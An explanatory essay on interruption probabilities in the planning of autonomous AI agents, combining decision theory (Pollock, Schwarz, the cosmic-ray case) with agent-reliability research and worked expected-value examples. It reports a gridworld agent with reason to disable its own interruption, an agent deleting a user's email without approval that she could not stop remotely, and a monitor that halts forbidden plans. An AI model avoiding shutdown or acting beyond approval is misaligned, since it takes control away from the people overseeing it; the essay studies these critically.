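# Ignoring small probabilities of interruption in the planning of autonomous AI systems

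## What can come between a decision and its execution

An autonomous agent first decides on an action and then carries it out. Planning methods, which an agent uses to compare possible actions, often treat the second step as certain. For example, a coding agent, a program in which a language model writes commands and other software runs them, might decide to install a set of Python libraries. The installation starts, but the operating system kills the process before the command returns. The installation the agent decided on has then happened only in part or not at all.

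Anthropic encountered this case while testing agents on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks (*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, 2026). One task is to fit a Bayesian network, and some models begin by installing the usual data-science libraries. Under a tight memory limit, the container (the isolated environment where the commands run) runs out of memory and stops during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution.

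An interruption here is any event after a decision that stops the agent from carrying it out as decided. The interruption probability, p, is the chance that such an event occurs between the decision and the end of the action. The three kinds of interruption are crashes, shutdowns and losses of control.

### Crash, shutdown and loss of control

The failed installation is a crash, in which the process fails without anyone intending to stop the agent. Such crashes are not unusual. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench under six resource settings, with the same model and tasks, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 per cent under strict limits to 2.1 per cent with three times the allowance and 0.5 per cent with no cap. Terminal-Bench has since recalibrated its time, processor and memory allowances using Anthropic's method, and version 4.0 produces fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, so the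 higher figures apply to a particular configuration.

In a shutdown, a person or a supervising system stops the agent on purpose. GitHub's documentation for Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent, describes a routine shutdown. When the user presses Ctrl+C, any file write already in progress completes, and the agent abandons its other planned changes. Shutdown was harder in February 2026, when Summer Yue, a director of AI safety work at Meta, found an agent called OpenClaw deleting her email without her approval and could not stop it from her phone. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she had to run to the computer and kill every process on it.

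Loss of control differs from the other two in that the agent keeps running but loses command over its own process, tools or effectors (the motors or other devices through which a machine acts). The phrase more often refers to people losing control over AI, which is not the meaning here. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a fault of this type for months. A brief network failure could leave a session running while every later call to an affected tool failed, and could cut the session off from commands still running on a remote machine. *Session Resilience at Last* (2026), an independent site's article based on OpenAI's change log and users' bug reports, dates the repair to two releases in June 2026.

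When an agent chooses between actions, what an interruption is called matters less than a few facts about it, the first being whether the agent can change its probability. Often it can. On the Bayesian network task, the models that wrote the mathematics using only Python's standard library avoided the memory-intensive installation. In the Codex case, the causes (a Wi-Fi fault, a reconnecting private network, an expired address) were outside the agent's control, though an agent can still choose how long a job to run over a remote connection.

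When the interruption is a shutdown, an agent's influence over its probability is a problem in itself, because an agent that avoids its off switch takes a decision away from a person. Avoiding a memory crash, by contrast, is good engineering. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple version of the shutdown case. An agent on a small grid must walk through a corridor to a goal, and one cell of the corridor has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it there until the episode ends. A reward-maximising agent has a reason to press a button elsewhere on the grid that disables the interruption, even though reaching the button makes the walk longer.

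Whether the agent resumes its work after an interruption depends largely on what survived. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) tests two kinds of failure. In a temporary break, the call survives and the agent needs only a way to resume it. In the other kind, the process loses everything it held in memory, and the agent needs a record stored outside the process to continue. Across 72 matched pairs of runs with a temporary break, agents recovered every time they could resume the call and never when they could not. After a loss of memory, agents likewise always recovered with an outside record and never without one. The experiments tested each remedy only on the failure it suits, so these results do not show how often agents recover in general.

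Commercial agents now have some of this machinery. OpenAI's *Unlocking the Codex harness* explains that Codex stores a conversation's history so that the conversation can resume later. According to Anthropic, its coding agent, Claude Code, tries up to five times to reconnect when certain tool servers disconnect. After a crash, a person or another program still has to restart the process, and after a shutdown, whoever stopped it normally decides whether to restart it. A restarted agent may not do what the interrupted one had decided to do. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that running a task again generates a new output from the language model, and the new run may repeat effects that the old one already had on outside systems.

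An interruption can also leave the work incomplete or in an unknown state. Stopping Copilot with Ctrl+C leaves each file whole, even if the set of changes is incomplete. The state is harder to determine when the work involves outside services. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, consider an agent whose request to create something, such as a software release, has timed out, and whose lookup finds no such release. The request may have failed, it may still be running and go through later, or it may have gone through without showing up in the lookup. Sending it again completes the task if the request failed, and otherwise produces a duplicate. *Agent libOS* (2026) presents a design for an agent runtime that can safely abandon an action if it can certify that sending the request never began. If sending may have begun, the runtime treats the outcome as unknown, and does not take even the death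 of the process as evidence that nothing happened.

Agents handle this ambiguity better when they check before retrying. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that agents that retried without checking duplicated actions in 32, 52 and 76 per cent of runs at low, medium and high fault levels, compared with 0, 16 and 20 per cent for agents that checked first. Newer models still duplicate work. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li in which work that completed late was duplicated in 65 per cent of cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and 25 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. The same study found no duplicates in 432 repeats that reused the original idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.

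An agent also cannot always return to an earlier state. Claude Code saves checkpoints of the files it edits, but Anthropic warns that rewinding to one does not undo changes made by shell commands. *DeltaBox* (2026) identifies the same gap in LangGraph and LangChain, two frameworks for building agents, whose checkpoints save the agent's logical state but not the effects of its commands on the machine.

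### The value of an option that may not finish

Expected value is the average of an option's possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The corridor shows how it works. Leike and colleagues give the agent 50 points for reaching the goal and take away 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Suppose, to have round numbers, that the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour over the button takes 20. An agent that takes the direct route and gets through ends with 50 − 10 = 40 points. If the corridor stops it, it goes on losing a point per step until the episode ends, and finishes at −100. The expected value of the direct route is therefore

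0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−100) = −30.

The detour brings 50 − 20 = 30 points for certain, so an agent that maximises expected value goes to the button.

The 40 points are the direct route's completion value, V: the expected value of an option if the agent carries it out in full. The −100 is its interrupted value, W: the expected value of the option if an interruption occurs. In general,

expected value = (1 − p) × V + p × W.

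If an interruption stopped the agent only once in a hundred passages through the corridor, the direct route would be worth 0.99 × 40 + 0.01 × (−100) = 38.6 points. That is more than the detour is worth, so an agent unaware of the interruption would make the same choice as one that accounted for it exactly.

W has to include the state in which the interruption leaves the half-done work, and it is easy to get wrong. A planner might wrongly set it to zero, assuming that an action that doesn't happen changes nothing. For example, an agent that moves a record by deleting the old copy before writing the new one can leave no record at all if it is interrupted between the two steps. Often W is an average over states that the agent cannot tell apart. *RetryBench* gives equal weight to its three histories of a timed-out request, as a scoring convention rather than an estimate of how often each occurs.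 Under that weighting, repeating the request without protection produces a duplicate in two cases out of three, while giving up leaves the task undone in one out of three.

An interruption also differs from an action that the agent completes but that turns out badly. Pryor and Collins (1996), in *Planning for Contingencies*, use the example of a faulty soft-drink machine, in which the buyer pays, makes a selection, and gets nothing. The buyer did everything that the plan required, so getting nothing is one of the possible results of a completed action and belongs in V. If somebody had dragged the buyer away before the selection, that would have been an interruption. The agent may be unable to tell which of the two has happened, because it may see only that no answer has come. Some of the agents in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) worked under a written rule that a timeout or dropped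 connection "does not mean the action failed".

Keeping the two separate also avoids the assumption that every interruption is a loss. OpenClaw's deletions were executed actions with bad results, and killing the processes was the interruption. For Yue, W was higher than V, whatever a planner inside the agent might have calculated. In a milder case, from Anthropic's data, most of the tasks that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway, because the agent was not on the way to a correct solution. Tripling the allowance removed nearly two-thirds of the infrastructure errors but changed the success rate by no more than noise, so the number of interruptions is a poor measure of the harm they do.

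The probability p covers the whole period from decision to completion, which makes it awkward for comparing a short action with a long one. The hazard rate is better for that comparison. It is the chance of an interruption per unit of time or per step, given that none has happened yet. Anthropic's figure of 5.8 per cent is per task, and a task may contain many commands, so it is not the chance that the next command fails. The hazard rate may also vary from step to step. In the Bayesian network example, much of the danger is in a single step, the installation.

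### Three senses of "ignoring"

One way to ignore small chances of interruption is to leave interruption out of the model the planner uses to compare options. Classical planners, the AI systems descended from the 1971 program STRIPS, normally did this. According to Pryor and Collins, such planners assume, among other things, that all change in the world comes from the planner's own actions. Even their own system, Cassandra, which plans for uncertain results, leaves out interference during execution unless it can treat the interference as something unknown at the start. They defend the simplifying assumptions on practical grounds, arguing that relying on them may be worthwhile if the planner's uncertainty is small or if recovering from a failure takes few resources. On this defence, leaving interruption out is an approximation that is harmless as long as it does not change the choice by much.

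Rounding down requires a stronger claim than leaving an interruption out. The planner has a probability for the interruption but treats it as zero because it falls below some threshold. This can lead the planner to choose an option with lower expected value. Suppose the direct route is again worth 40 points, but now the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of an interruption that would lose it 100 million points. The route's expected value is then about −60, well below the detour's 30, but an agent that rounds one in a million down to zero still takes the direct route. Defending that choice requires arguing that expected value is the wrong guide at such odds. Saving computation might excuse leaving an interruption out, but it doesn't help to defend rounding down.

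Builders can also make an agent disregard interruption by design, so that its choices do not respond to the chance of shutdown, whatever its size. Leike and colleagues want an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption. Their hidden score counts only the episodes in which no interruption occurs, so the direct route outscores the alternative 40 to 30, although the corridor stops the agent half the time. An agent that had simply left interruption out of its model would also take the direct route, but a 50 per cent risk is too large to leave out on the grounds that it is small. The case for disregard by design rests instead on wanting people to be able to stop the agent.

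Which of these approaches is justified depends partly on how much anyone knows about the failure rate, p. Leaving p out seems to require only some assurance that it is too low to alter the choice, whereas rounding it down requires knowing which side of a threshold it lies on. Disregarding p by design, if that works, does not require knowing it at all. The rate is hard to determine. In Anthropic's tests, the infrastructure error rate for one model on one set of tasks varied more than tenfold when only the resource limits changed.

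## What an agent chooses when the action may not happen

The average (1 − p) × V + p × W treats an interruption as one of the things that may follow a decision. Classical decision theory, the work on rational choice that goes back to Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Leonard Savage, usually leaves it out. In its standard form, the expected value of an action A is

EV(A) = Σ U(O) × PROB(O/A),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, U(O) is the utility (the numerical value) of an outcome, and PROB(O/A) is the probability of that outcome given that the agent performs A. Every probability in the sum already supposes that the action happens. The sum therefore gives V, the completion value, and p doesn't appear in it, however large p may be.

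### Action omnipotence

The philosopher John Pollock gave the name "action omnipotence" to the assumption that agents can infallibly perform whatever they choose. In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, Pollock (2002) argued that choosing the action with the highest expected value is reasonable only if this assumption holds. Suppose he is choosing between going to a movie and staying at home with a book, and he would enjoy the movie more. He can get there only by bus, and he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a bus strike. The possible strike bears on his choice, but it does not change the expected value of going to the movie, which is an average over what happens if he goes.

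Pollock notes that practical decision analysts redescribe such a problem. They compare staying at home with *trying* to go to the movie, and treat the strike as a possible outcome of trying. This works in general only if there is some kind of action that an agent cannot fail at, and Pollock could not find one.

Simple bodily movements do not qualify. Suppose someone offers you ten dollars to wiggle your left index finger in ten minutes, or a hundred to wiggle the right one, which is paralysed and may not recover by then. If you compare the expected values of the two movements, you will choose the right finger even if it is very unlikely to recover.

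Pollock doubts that an agent can always decide to do something, even though deciding happens inside the agent and so seems safer than acting. An addicted smoker, for example, may be unable to decide to stop in any serious sense. Pollock's main objection to choosing decisions instead of actions is that a decision has consequences of its own. Deciding to run for Congress might anger his wife and make him feel guilty, while running might do neither, because she might come to find it exciting and he might see that it was right. He concludes that the consequences of deciding are the wrong basis for judging whether to run.

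Pollock imagines deciding to go to the grocery store and then being too distracted all afternoon to go. The chance of this lowers the value of the decision, but Pollock thinks it has no bearing on whether he should go. This view is harder to accept for an autonomous system. If a job waits in a queue until its deadline has passed, the result may be the same as if the process had crashed, so a planner choosing between that job and a quicker one has reason to take the queue into account.

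Pollock once thought that agents can always try to perform an action, but he gives a counterexample to this view. Someone shows you a wooden block, burns it in an incinerator, and asks you to paint it red. You can't paint it, and because you know it is gone, nothing you could do would count as trying. If you wrongly believed the block was in front of a set of paint sprayers, you could try by throwing the switch. An agent's ability to try therefore depends on what it believes, and also on whether it has a plan and the resources and knowledge the plan requires.

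His more general reason is that every decision comes before its action, because at the instant of acting the agent is already either doing the thing or not, and it is too late to decide. In the gap, which may be years or a fraction of a second, the agent's resources, its beliefs and the world can all change. So even an agent that is certain of its present state cannot be certain that it will be able to try when the time comes. An action would be infallible only if the agent were certain that it could try and certain that it would succeed if it tried. If only necessary truths have probability 1, as some philosophers hold, no action could meet this standard.

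### From the chance of trying to the value of an action

If no actions are infallible, the way of evaluating them has to change. Pollock builds his replacement by correcting a series of simpler proposals.

The obvious proposal is to multiply the expected value of the action by the chance of succeeding:

EV(A) × PROB(A/try-A).

Multiplying the value of a successful action by its chance of success goes wrong because some downsides come from the attempt itself. Someone who tries to move a boulder with a pry bar and fails has still used energy and may have pulled a muscle. The multiplication discounts these downsides as if a failed attempt had none. The expected value of trying, EV(try-A), avoids this error because it averages over successful and failed attempts and includes the downsides of both.

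EV(try-A) still supposes that the attempt takes place. In Pollock's war game, a commander plans to attack with an airplane that the enemy may destroy before anyone can use it. If the plane is gone, there will be no attempt. So it seems natural to multiply again, this time by the chance of being able to try:

EV(try-A) × PROB(can-try-A).

Pollock's ten-dollar example shows what is wrong with multiplying the value of trying an action by the probability of being able to try it. You will receive ten dollars whatever you do. Action A brings ten dollars more and is sure to succeed if you can try it, but you have only a 50 per cent chance of being able to try. Action B brings one extra dollar and is certain to be possible. Trying A is worth $20 and trying B is worth $11, so B scores higher on this measure, at 1 × 11 = $11 against 0.5 × 20 = $10 for A. But A is clearly better, because an even chance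 of ten extra dollars is worth $5 on average, compared with the one dollar B adds.

It is a mistake to discount the ten dollars by the probability of being able to try the action, because you receive them in any case. That probability affects only the marginal value, which is the amount the action adds. Pollock measures this value against "nil", which means performing none of the alternatives under consideration. A then comes to 0.5 × (20 − 10) = $5 and B to 1 × (11 − 10) = $1, so A correctly ranks above B.

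One more correction deals with actions that are possible only if something good has already happened. Suppose you have no money and a one-in-a-million chance of winning a $20 bill in a lottery, and consider the pointless action of holding a $20 bill and turning it round. You can try this only if you have won, so EV(try-A) is $20, while the value of doing nothing is almost zero. The difference makes it look as if turning the bill were worth nearly $20. The comparison has to be with doing nothing *in the case where you could have tried*, which is also worth $20, and the difference is then zero. With this correction, Pollock's measure is

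expected-utility(A) = PROB(can-try-A) × [EV(try-A) − EV(nil/can-try-A)].

Interruptions can affect two terms in the formula. If a process dies after the decision but before its first command, it never tries the action, and the chance of this lowers PROB(can-try-A). If it dies halfway through an installation, it has tried and failed, and EV(try-A) includes the effect of the half-installed libraries.

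The measure may look like a patchwork, but Pollock shows that it is equivalent to something simple. Since an agent may turn out to be unable to try, choosing A amounts to adopting a conditional policy: try A if you can, and otherwise do none of the alternatives. Write c for the chance of being able to try. The expected value of the policy is

c × EV(try-A) + (1 − c) × EV(nil/cannot-try-A),

and the expected value of doing nothing from the start is

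c × EV(nil/can-try-A) + (1 − c) × EV(nil/cannot-try-A).

The terms for the case where the agent cannot try are identical, so they cancel on subtraction, leaving Pollock's measure. Every policy is compared with the same value of doing nothing, so ranking actions by this measure gives the same order as ranking the policies by their ordinary expected values. In the ten-dollar example, the policy for A is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = $15 and the policy for B is worth $11. These are $5 and $1 more than the guaranteed ten dollars, as before.

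For an interruption that comes before the action starts, the policy's value is (1 − p) × V + p × W, where p = 1 − c and W is the value of doing nothing when the agent cannot try. The mistaken measure in the ten-dollar example amounts to setting W to zero.

Pollock's policy also assumes that an agent that cannot try its chosen action does none of the others instead. Suppose the movie is worth 10 to someone, the book 6 and doing neither 0. If there is an even chance of a bus strike, the policy of going to the movie if possible is worth 5, so he should stay home and read. But if he can walk to the bus stop, find no bus and go home to read without losing any value, setting out is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Pollock mentions policies with a second action as a fallback but does not need them for his argument. They matter for autonomous systems because an agent that has lost one tool may still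 be able to use another.

Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, later replaced one term, EV(try-A), with EV(try-A/can-try-A). The two are equal under ordinary conditional probability, because an agent that tries an action must have been able to try it. They can differ under the causal probability that Pollock prefers, which carries the effects of an action forward in time and does not use the action as evidence about the past. In the war game, if the airplane is still there at the time of the attack, it is more likely that earlier raids crippled the enemy's air force and that the attack will succeed. The value of trying should take account of that evidence.

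### What the agent is choosing between

Pollock treats ordinary actions as an agent's options but changes how to value them. Other philosophers keep the standard definition of expected value and change the list of options. Their proposals differ in where the chance of interruption enters the calculation.

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, explains why ordinary actions make bad options under the standard definition. He is almost sure that he can raise his arms, but there is a small chance that his muscles have just stopped working. If "I raise my arms" is an option, its expected value is calculated on the assumption that his arms go up, and therefore that he is not paralysed. The option then looks attractive simply because it rules out paralysis, which is no reason to raise his arms. Likewise, an agent that counted "I finish the installation" as an option would value it partly because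 finishing implies that the machine had enough memory.

One remedy is to treat an agent's options as attempts to act, an idea Pollock finds in a passing remark by Richard Jeffrey. In the paralysed finger example, trying to wiggle the right finger is worth $100 times the chance that it will move, so it is the better choice if that chance is above one in ten. An interruption during the attempt becomes an ordinary uncertain outcome. The calculation still leaves out interruptions that prevent the attempt, so Pollock adds the factor PROB(can-try-A), the probability that the agent can try action A.

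Brian Hedden proposed in 2012 that options are decisions. On this view, everything that happens after the decision is part of its outcome, so every interruption counts, whether it comes before the action starts or during it. Hedden also argued that what an agent can decide does not depend on outside facts it may not know. Schwarz disagrees, because a demon might be watching the agent's brain, ready to step in if it detects a particular decision coming. Hedden accepts that such an agent lacks the ability to decide, and holds that decision theory does not apply to it.

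Schwarz also finds the description of decisions too coarse. A marksman aiming at a distant target controls which of thousands of slightly different postures he takes, and "I decide to hit the target" does not distinguish between them. He also could not list the exact forces in his joints that he was choosing.

In another proposal, which Schwarz calls largely forgotten, Jeffrey identifies an option with a set of probabilities. A robot that sends its motors the command to move left might have the option of moving left with probability 0.8 and staying where it is with probability 0.2. The chance of failure is then part of the option. Schwarz thinks this is partly right, but asks how the robot would know these probabilities. If it learns that the floor is probably slippery, the option may become an even chance of moving or staying. Programmers could not write a fixed formula that covers every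 such change.

Schwarz's own solution is to give each command a bare label in the agent's system of beliefs, one that doesn't mean "I move left" or "I decide to move left". The label's connection to events in the world is probabilistic, not logical, and the agent learns it by issuing the command and observing the result. The robot might find that the command leads to a move 90 per cent of the time and learn which conditions make it fail. Schwarz points out that artificial intelligence already represents actions in roughly this way, using transition models that give the probability of each next state for a given state and command. For interruption, this means that an agent estimates p from its record, as it would any other fact about what its commands do.

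Schwarz argues that people can usually skip the full calculation and use ordinary descriptions such as "eat a berry from the shrub", because including far-fetched cases of failure would rarely change the recommendation. When failure is a more salient possibility, they can go back to "decide to eat a berry". This defends leaving interruption out as an approximation, but Schwarz supports it only by plausibility and does not derive a limit on the error.

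Schwarz acknowledges a gap in his account. Suppose an agent suspects that a demon will strike it down on detecting that it is about to decide to turn left. Intuitively, this is a reason not to decide to turn left. But the strike would prevent the decision, so the probability of a strike *given* the decision is zero, and the expected value of the decision leaves out the danger. Schwarz says that decision theory might have to set such cases aside. A monitor that halts a process when it detects a forbidden plan forming would create the same problem. The halt would come before the decision, so it would not be an interruption in the sense used here. But treating options as decisions would still leave out the halt, just as treating them as actions leaves out the bus strike.

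### The cosmic-ray case

In Schwarz's example of the arms, an agent wrongly counts good news in favor of an action. An agent can also wrongly count bad news against an action, and then even a tiny probability of malfunction can reverse its choice. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), first issued as a technical report of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, seems to contain the earliest example of this second error. In that example, an agent is almost certain to take a worse action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it takes the best action, the rays have compromised it, so it would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. It may therefore conclude that the worse action is better.

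*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version of the problem with dollar amounts, in which an agent must take either $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a vanishingly small probability of making her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns that this has happened, she has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

Compared as attempts, the options present no difficulty. Let p be the probability of a ray, the same for both.

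| Attempt | No ray | Ray | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take $100 | 100 | 1 − 1,000 = −999 | 100 − 1,099p |
| Take $1 | 1 | 100 − 1,000 = −900 | 1 − 901p |

The two attempts have equal expected value when 99 = 198p, so trying to take $100 is better for every p below one half. The check-up costs each attempt 1,000p on average, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The same is true of any loss that is equally likely under every option. When p is one in a million, the attempts are worth about $99.999 and $0.999.

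Eve, the agent in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, follows evidential decision theory. She values an act by the outcome she would expect on learning that she had performed it, rather than by comparing attempts. Suppose Eve is certain that she will take $1 unless a ray hits her. If she then learned that she had taken $100, she would have to conclude that a ray had hit her. She therefore values taking $100 at 100 − 1,000 = −$900 and taking $1 at $1, so she takes the $1. Her belief is self-confirming, because she takes $100 only when a ray hits her, and she then loses $900 overall.

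Making the ray rarer does not help her. Let q be Eve's probability that she will decide on $100. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a ray given that she takes $100 is

(1 − q)p / [(1 − q)p + q(1 − p)].

If q is zero, the probability of a ray given that Eve takes the $100 equals 1 for any p above zero. When p and q are both small, their ratio is what matters. With a ray probability of one in a million, Eve prefers the $1 only if q is below about nine in a million. If she gives herself even a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding on $100, the probability of a ray given that act falls to about one in a thousand, and the act is worth about $99. An artificial agent that learned the value of its actions from its own log could make Eve's mistake if it had only ever taken some good action while malfunctioning. Occasionally trying the action on purpose would correct its estimate.

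Yudkowsky and Soares designed the case to answer a defence of evidential decision theory. If Eve is *completely* certain that she will take $1, any probability conditional on her taking $100 is undefined, so she cannot evaluate that option. Defenders reply that nobody is that certain, since a cosmic ray could always change what one does. Eve still takes the $1 in this example, even though it allows for such a ray.

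*Decisions are not about changing the world*, an online essay from 2018, is a direct reply. It interprets "the opposite of what she would have done" as attempting one thing, ending up doing the other, and realising it afterwards. It then lists the possible worlds with their probabilities and finds, as in the table, that $100 is the better attempt for any p below 50 per cent. The calculation is correct, but it compares attempts, whereas Eve was comparing "I take $1" with "I take $100". The essay therefore shows how to avoid the trap, but not that evidential reasoning about acts avoids it.

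The 50 per cent threshold also depends on the essay's assumption that a swap is equally likely in both directions. If rays affected only agents attempting to take $100, that attempt would have an expected value of 100 − 1,099p dollars, while attempting to take $1 would yield $1 for certain. The $1 would then be the better attempt if p exceeded about 9 per cent.

Causal decision theory, in which the agent considers what its act would bring about, also avoids Eve's mistake. So does functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed alternative, in which the agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output. Agents of both kinds would take the $100 even if told that they do so only when a ray has hit them. But a causal agent can still go wrong if it treats the physical act as its option. It then holds the chance of a ray fixed at p, and values taking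 the $100 at 100 − 1,000p and taking the $1 at 1 − 1,000p. Taking the $100 has the higher value at every p, even above one half, where the agent is more likely to end up with $100 by attempting to take $1. This is action omnipotence again, since the calculation assumes that the agent can take the $100 at will, but the error is harmless when p is small.

The cosmic-ray case belongs to an older dispute over evidential decision theory. In 1981, David Lewis complained that the theory recommends "managing the news", choosing acts because they would be welcome evidence and not because they do any good. His example was Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already filled a box or left it empty based on its prediction of the agent's choice. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis's complaint but deny that Newcomb's problem establishes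 it, because other theories, including functional decision theory, recommend the same choice there. The cosmic-ray case has no predictor, and causal and functional decision theory both recommend against Eve's choice.

Whether an evidential agent can avoid the problem by treating its options as decisions depends on when the ray strikes. If it strikes after the decision, it is an interruption in which Eve loses control of the hand that takes the money. Her decision to take $100 is then no evidence of a ray, and she can value it at 100 − 1,099p, provided that she gives herself some chance of making it. If the ray strikes during her deliberation and changes the decision itself, then finding that she has decided on $100 is again evidence of a ray, and she values that decision at −$900. To avoid this, she would have to be able to suppose that she decides on $100 without also supposing whatever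 would normally have made her do so.

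## When an interruption cannot change the choice

In the cosmic-ray case, the hospital check-up reduced the value of each attempt by $1,000p, so it did not affect which attempt was better. Many interruptions similarly make every option worse without changing which one is best. A planner that ignores them overrates its options but still picks the right one. Whether this holds depends on the options' completion values and interrupted values.

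### The test for one decision

Suppose an agent has two options, A and B, and faces the same interruption probability p whichever it chooses. Each option is worth (1 − p) × V + p × W. Subtracting one from the other gives

EV(A) − EV(B) = (1 − p)(V_A − V_B) + p(W_A − W_B).

A planner that ignores interruption compares only V_A with V_B. Let A be the option it prefers, so V_A > V_B. If the interrupted values are equal, the last term is zero, leaving (1 − p)(V_A − V_B), which is positive for every p below 1. A 90 per cent probability of interruption would cut A's lead to a tenth, but A would still be ahead. If A also has the higher interrupted value, both terms favour A, and again no p can change the choice.

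The choice can change only if A is better when completed and B is better when interrupted. A's lead then shrinks steadily as p rises, and it disappears at the break-even probability:

p* = (V_A − V_B) / [(V_A − V_B) + (W_B − W_A)].

The numerator is what the agent gains by choosing A if no interruption occurs. The denominator is that gain plus what the agent loses by choosing A if an interruption does occur. When the loss is much larger than the gain, p* is close to the gain divided by the loss.

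If p is below p*, leaving interruption out does no harm. If p is above p*, the planner chooses A when it should choose B, and its expected loss is

EV(B) − EV(A) = (p − p*) × [(V_A − V_B) + (W_B − W_A)].

This loss is zero when p equals p* and grows in proportion to the distance between them. A planner just on the wrong side of this break-even probability therefore loses almost nothing by choosing wrongly.

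When there are more than two options, each can be plotted as a straight line from V at p = 0 to W at p = 1. The agent should choose the option whose line is highest at the actual p. The option that is best without interruptions stays best until another line first crosses its own. The agent can therefore safely ignore interruption as long as p is below the smallest break-even probability between that option and any rival.

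### Moving a record

In the earlier example, an agent has to move a record from one place to another. It can delete the old record and then write the new one, or write the copy first and then delete the original. Copying first temporarily needs extra storage, so suppose it is worth 99 points when completed and deleting first is worth 100. An interrupted move is worth 0 if the agent copies first, because at worst it leaves a spare copy, and −10,000 if the agent deletes first, because it may leave no record at all.

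That −10,000 is an average over the possible times of the interruption. For example, a lost record might score −100,000 points, and one interruption in ten might come between deleting and writing.

Deleting first gains 1 point on completion and loses 10,000 on interruption, so the break-even probability is 1/(1 + 10,000) = 1/10,001.

| Interruption probability | Delete first | Copy first |
|---|---|---|
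| 0 | 100 | 99 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.90 | 99.00 |
| 1 in 10,001 | 98.99 | 98.99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 89.90 | 98.90 |
| 1 in 100 | −1.00 | 98.01 |

If the probability of interruption is one in a thousand, a planner that ignores it loses about 9 points per move on average. That probability is about ten times too large to ignore here, though many people would call it small. The break-even probability, 1 in 10,001 in this case, depends on how much damage an interruption would do. If a nightly backup raised the value of deleting first and then being interrupted to −100, the break-even probability would rise to 1 in 101, and ignoring a one-in-a-thousand chance of interruption would be harmless.

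Adding an option can create another probability at which the best choice changes. Suppose the agent could also log its progress so that a restarted process could finish the move. If this option is worth 97 points on completion and 50 after an interruption, copying first is best when the probability of interruption is between 1 in 10,001 and 1 in 26, and the logged move is best above that.

Some choices stay the same whatever the probability of interruption, p. Suppose an agent has to read two log files before it can write a report on them. Reading changes nothing on the machine, and the report is worthless until it covers both files. Reading the older file first gives a slightly better report, worth 100 points instead of 99. An interruption leaves the agent without a usable report in either order, so both orders have an interrupted value of 0. Reading the older file first is better by 1 −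 p points on average. This order is better whether p is one in a million or one half, so the agent doesn't need to know p for this choice and its builders don't need to measure it.

### Bringing the interrupted values together

Engineers can also make an interruption matter less to the choice without making it rarer. If they make the options closer in value when interrupted, p* rises, and a planner can safely ignore larger probabilities of interruption.

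*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software of this kind. Its example is an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then sends a confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, the agent can get a refund on the flight hold and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it cannot recall an email. Atomix therefore lets the agent make the reservations immediately but holds the email until all the bookings are ready to be made final. If a step fails, it cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email. A plan that sends the email early would otherwise have a much worse interrupted value than one that sends it last, but with this software the two plans end in nearly the same state.

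In a test of irreversible emails, Atomix blocked all 500 that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should. Mohammadi and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 on 30 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and gave each tool call a 30 per cent chance of failing. Atomix finished 57 per cent of the tasks with no stray effects, compared with 53 per cent for replaying from checkpoints and between 0 and 7 per cent for six other recovery methods. The failure rate was chosen as a stress test and does not estimate how often tools fail in use. The faults affected single calls while Atomix itself kept running. Mohammadi and colleagues do not claim that every effect would happen exactly once if the whole system crashed, so a crash could still leave the options with different interrupted values.

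*Cordon* (2026) presents a design closer to copying first, which makes reversible changes in a shadow copy of the agent's workspace and holds outward-facing actions in an outbox until the task is ready to commit. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes undoing or compensating for the intermediate effects of a task that doesn't finish properly.

Most agents do not have this protection. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, calls rollback the rarest capability. Reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion, is rarer still. *ACRFence* (2026) examined 12 major agent frameworks and found none that guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. A builder who wants to leave interruption out of planning therefore has to check the value each action would have if interrupted.

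### Options with different exposure

The test assumes that p is the same for both options, but p often differs because a longer action gives an interruption more time to occur. The possibility of interruption can then change the choice even if both options would have the same value when interrupted.

Suppose the agent can analyse a log thoroughly in an hour, for 100 points, or quickly in a few minutes, for 99. An interrupted analysis earns 0. If the chance of an interruption is 2 per cent for the thorough analysis and 0.1 per cent for the quick one, the thorough analysis has an expected value of 98 points and the quick one about 98.9. A planner that ignores interruptions would choose the thorough one.

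If both options have the same interrupted value W but different interruption probabilities, the difference between them is

EV(A) − EV(B) = (1 − p_A)(V_A − W) − (1 − p_B)(V_B − W).

The relevant quantity for each option is V − W, the amount that completing it adds to W. Pollock makes the same kind of subtraction when he measures an action against doing nothing. When the probabilities are small, the longer option stays ahead roughly as long as its extra interruption probability is smaller than its percentage lead in V − W. In the log example the lead is 1 per cent, so the hour-long analysis remains the better choice with up to about one percentage point of extra risk. It would still be better if its interruption probability were 0.5 per cent and the shorter option's were 0.1 per cent.

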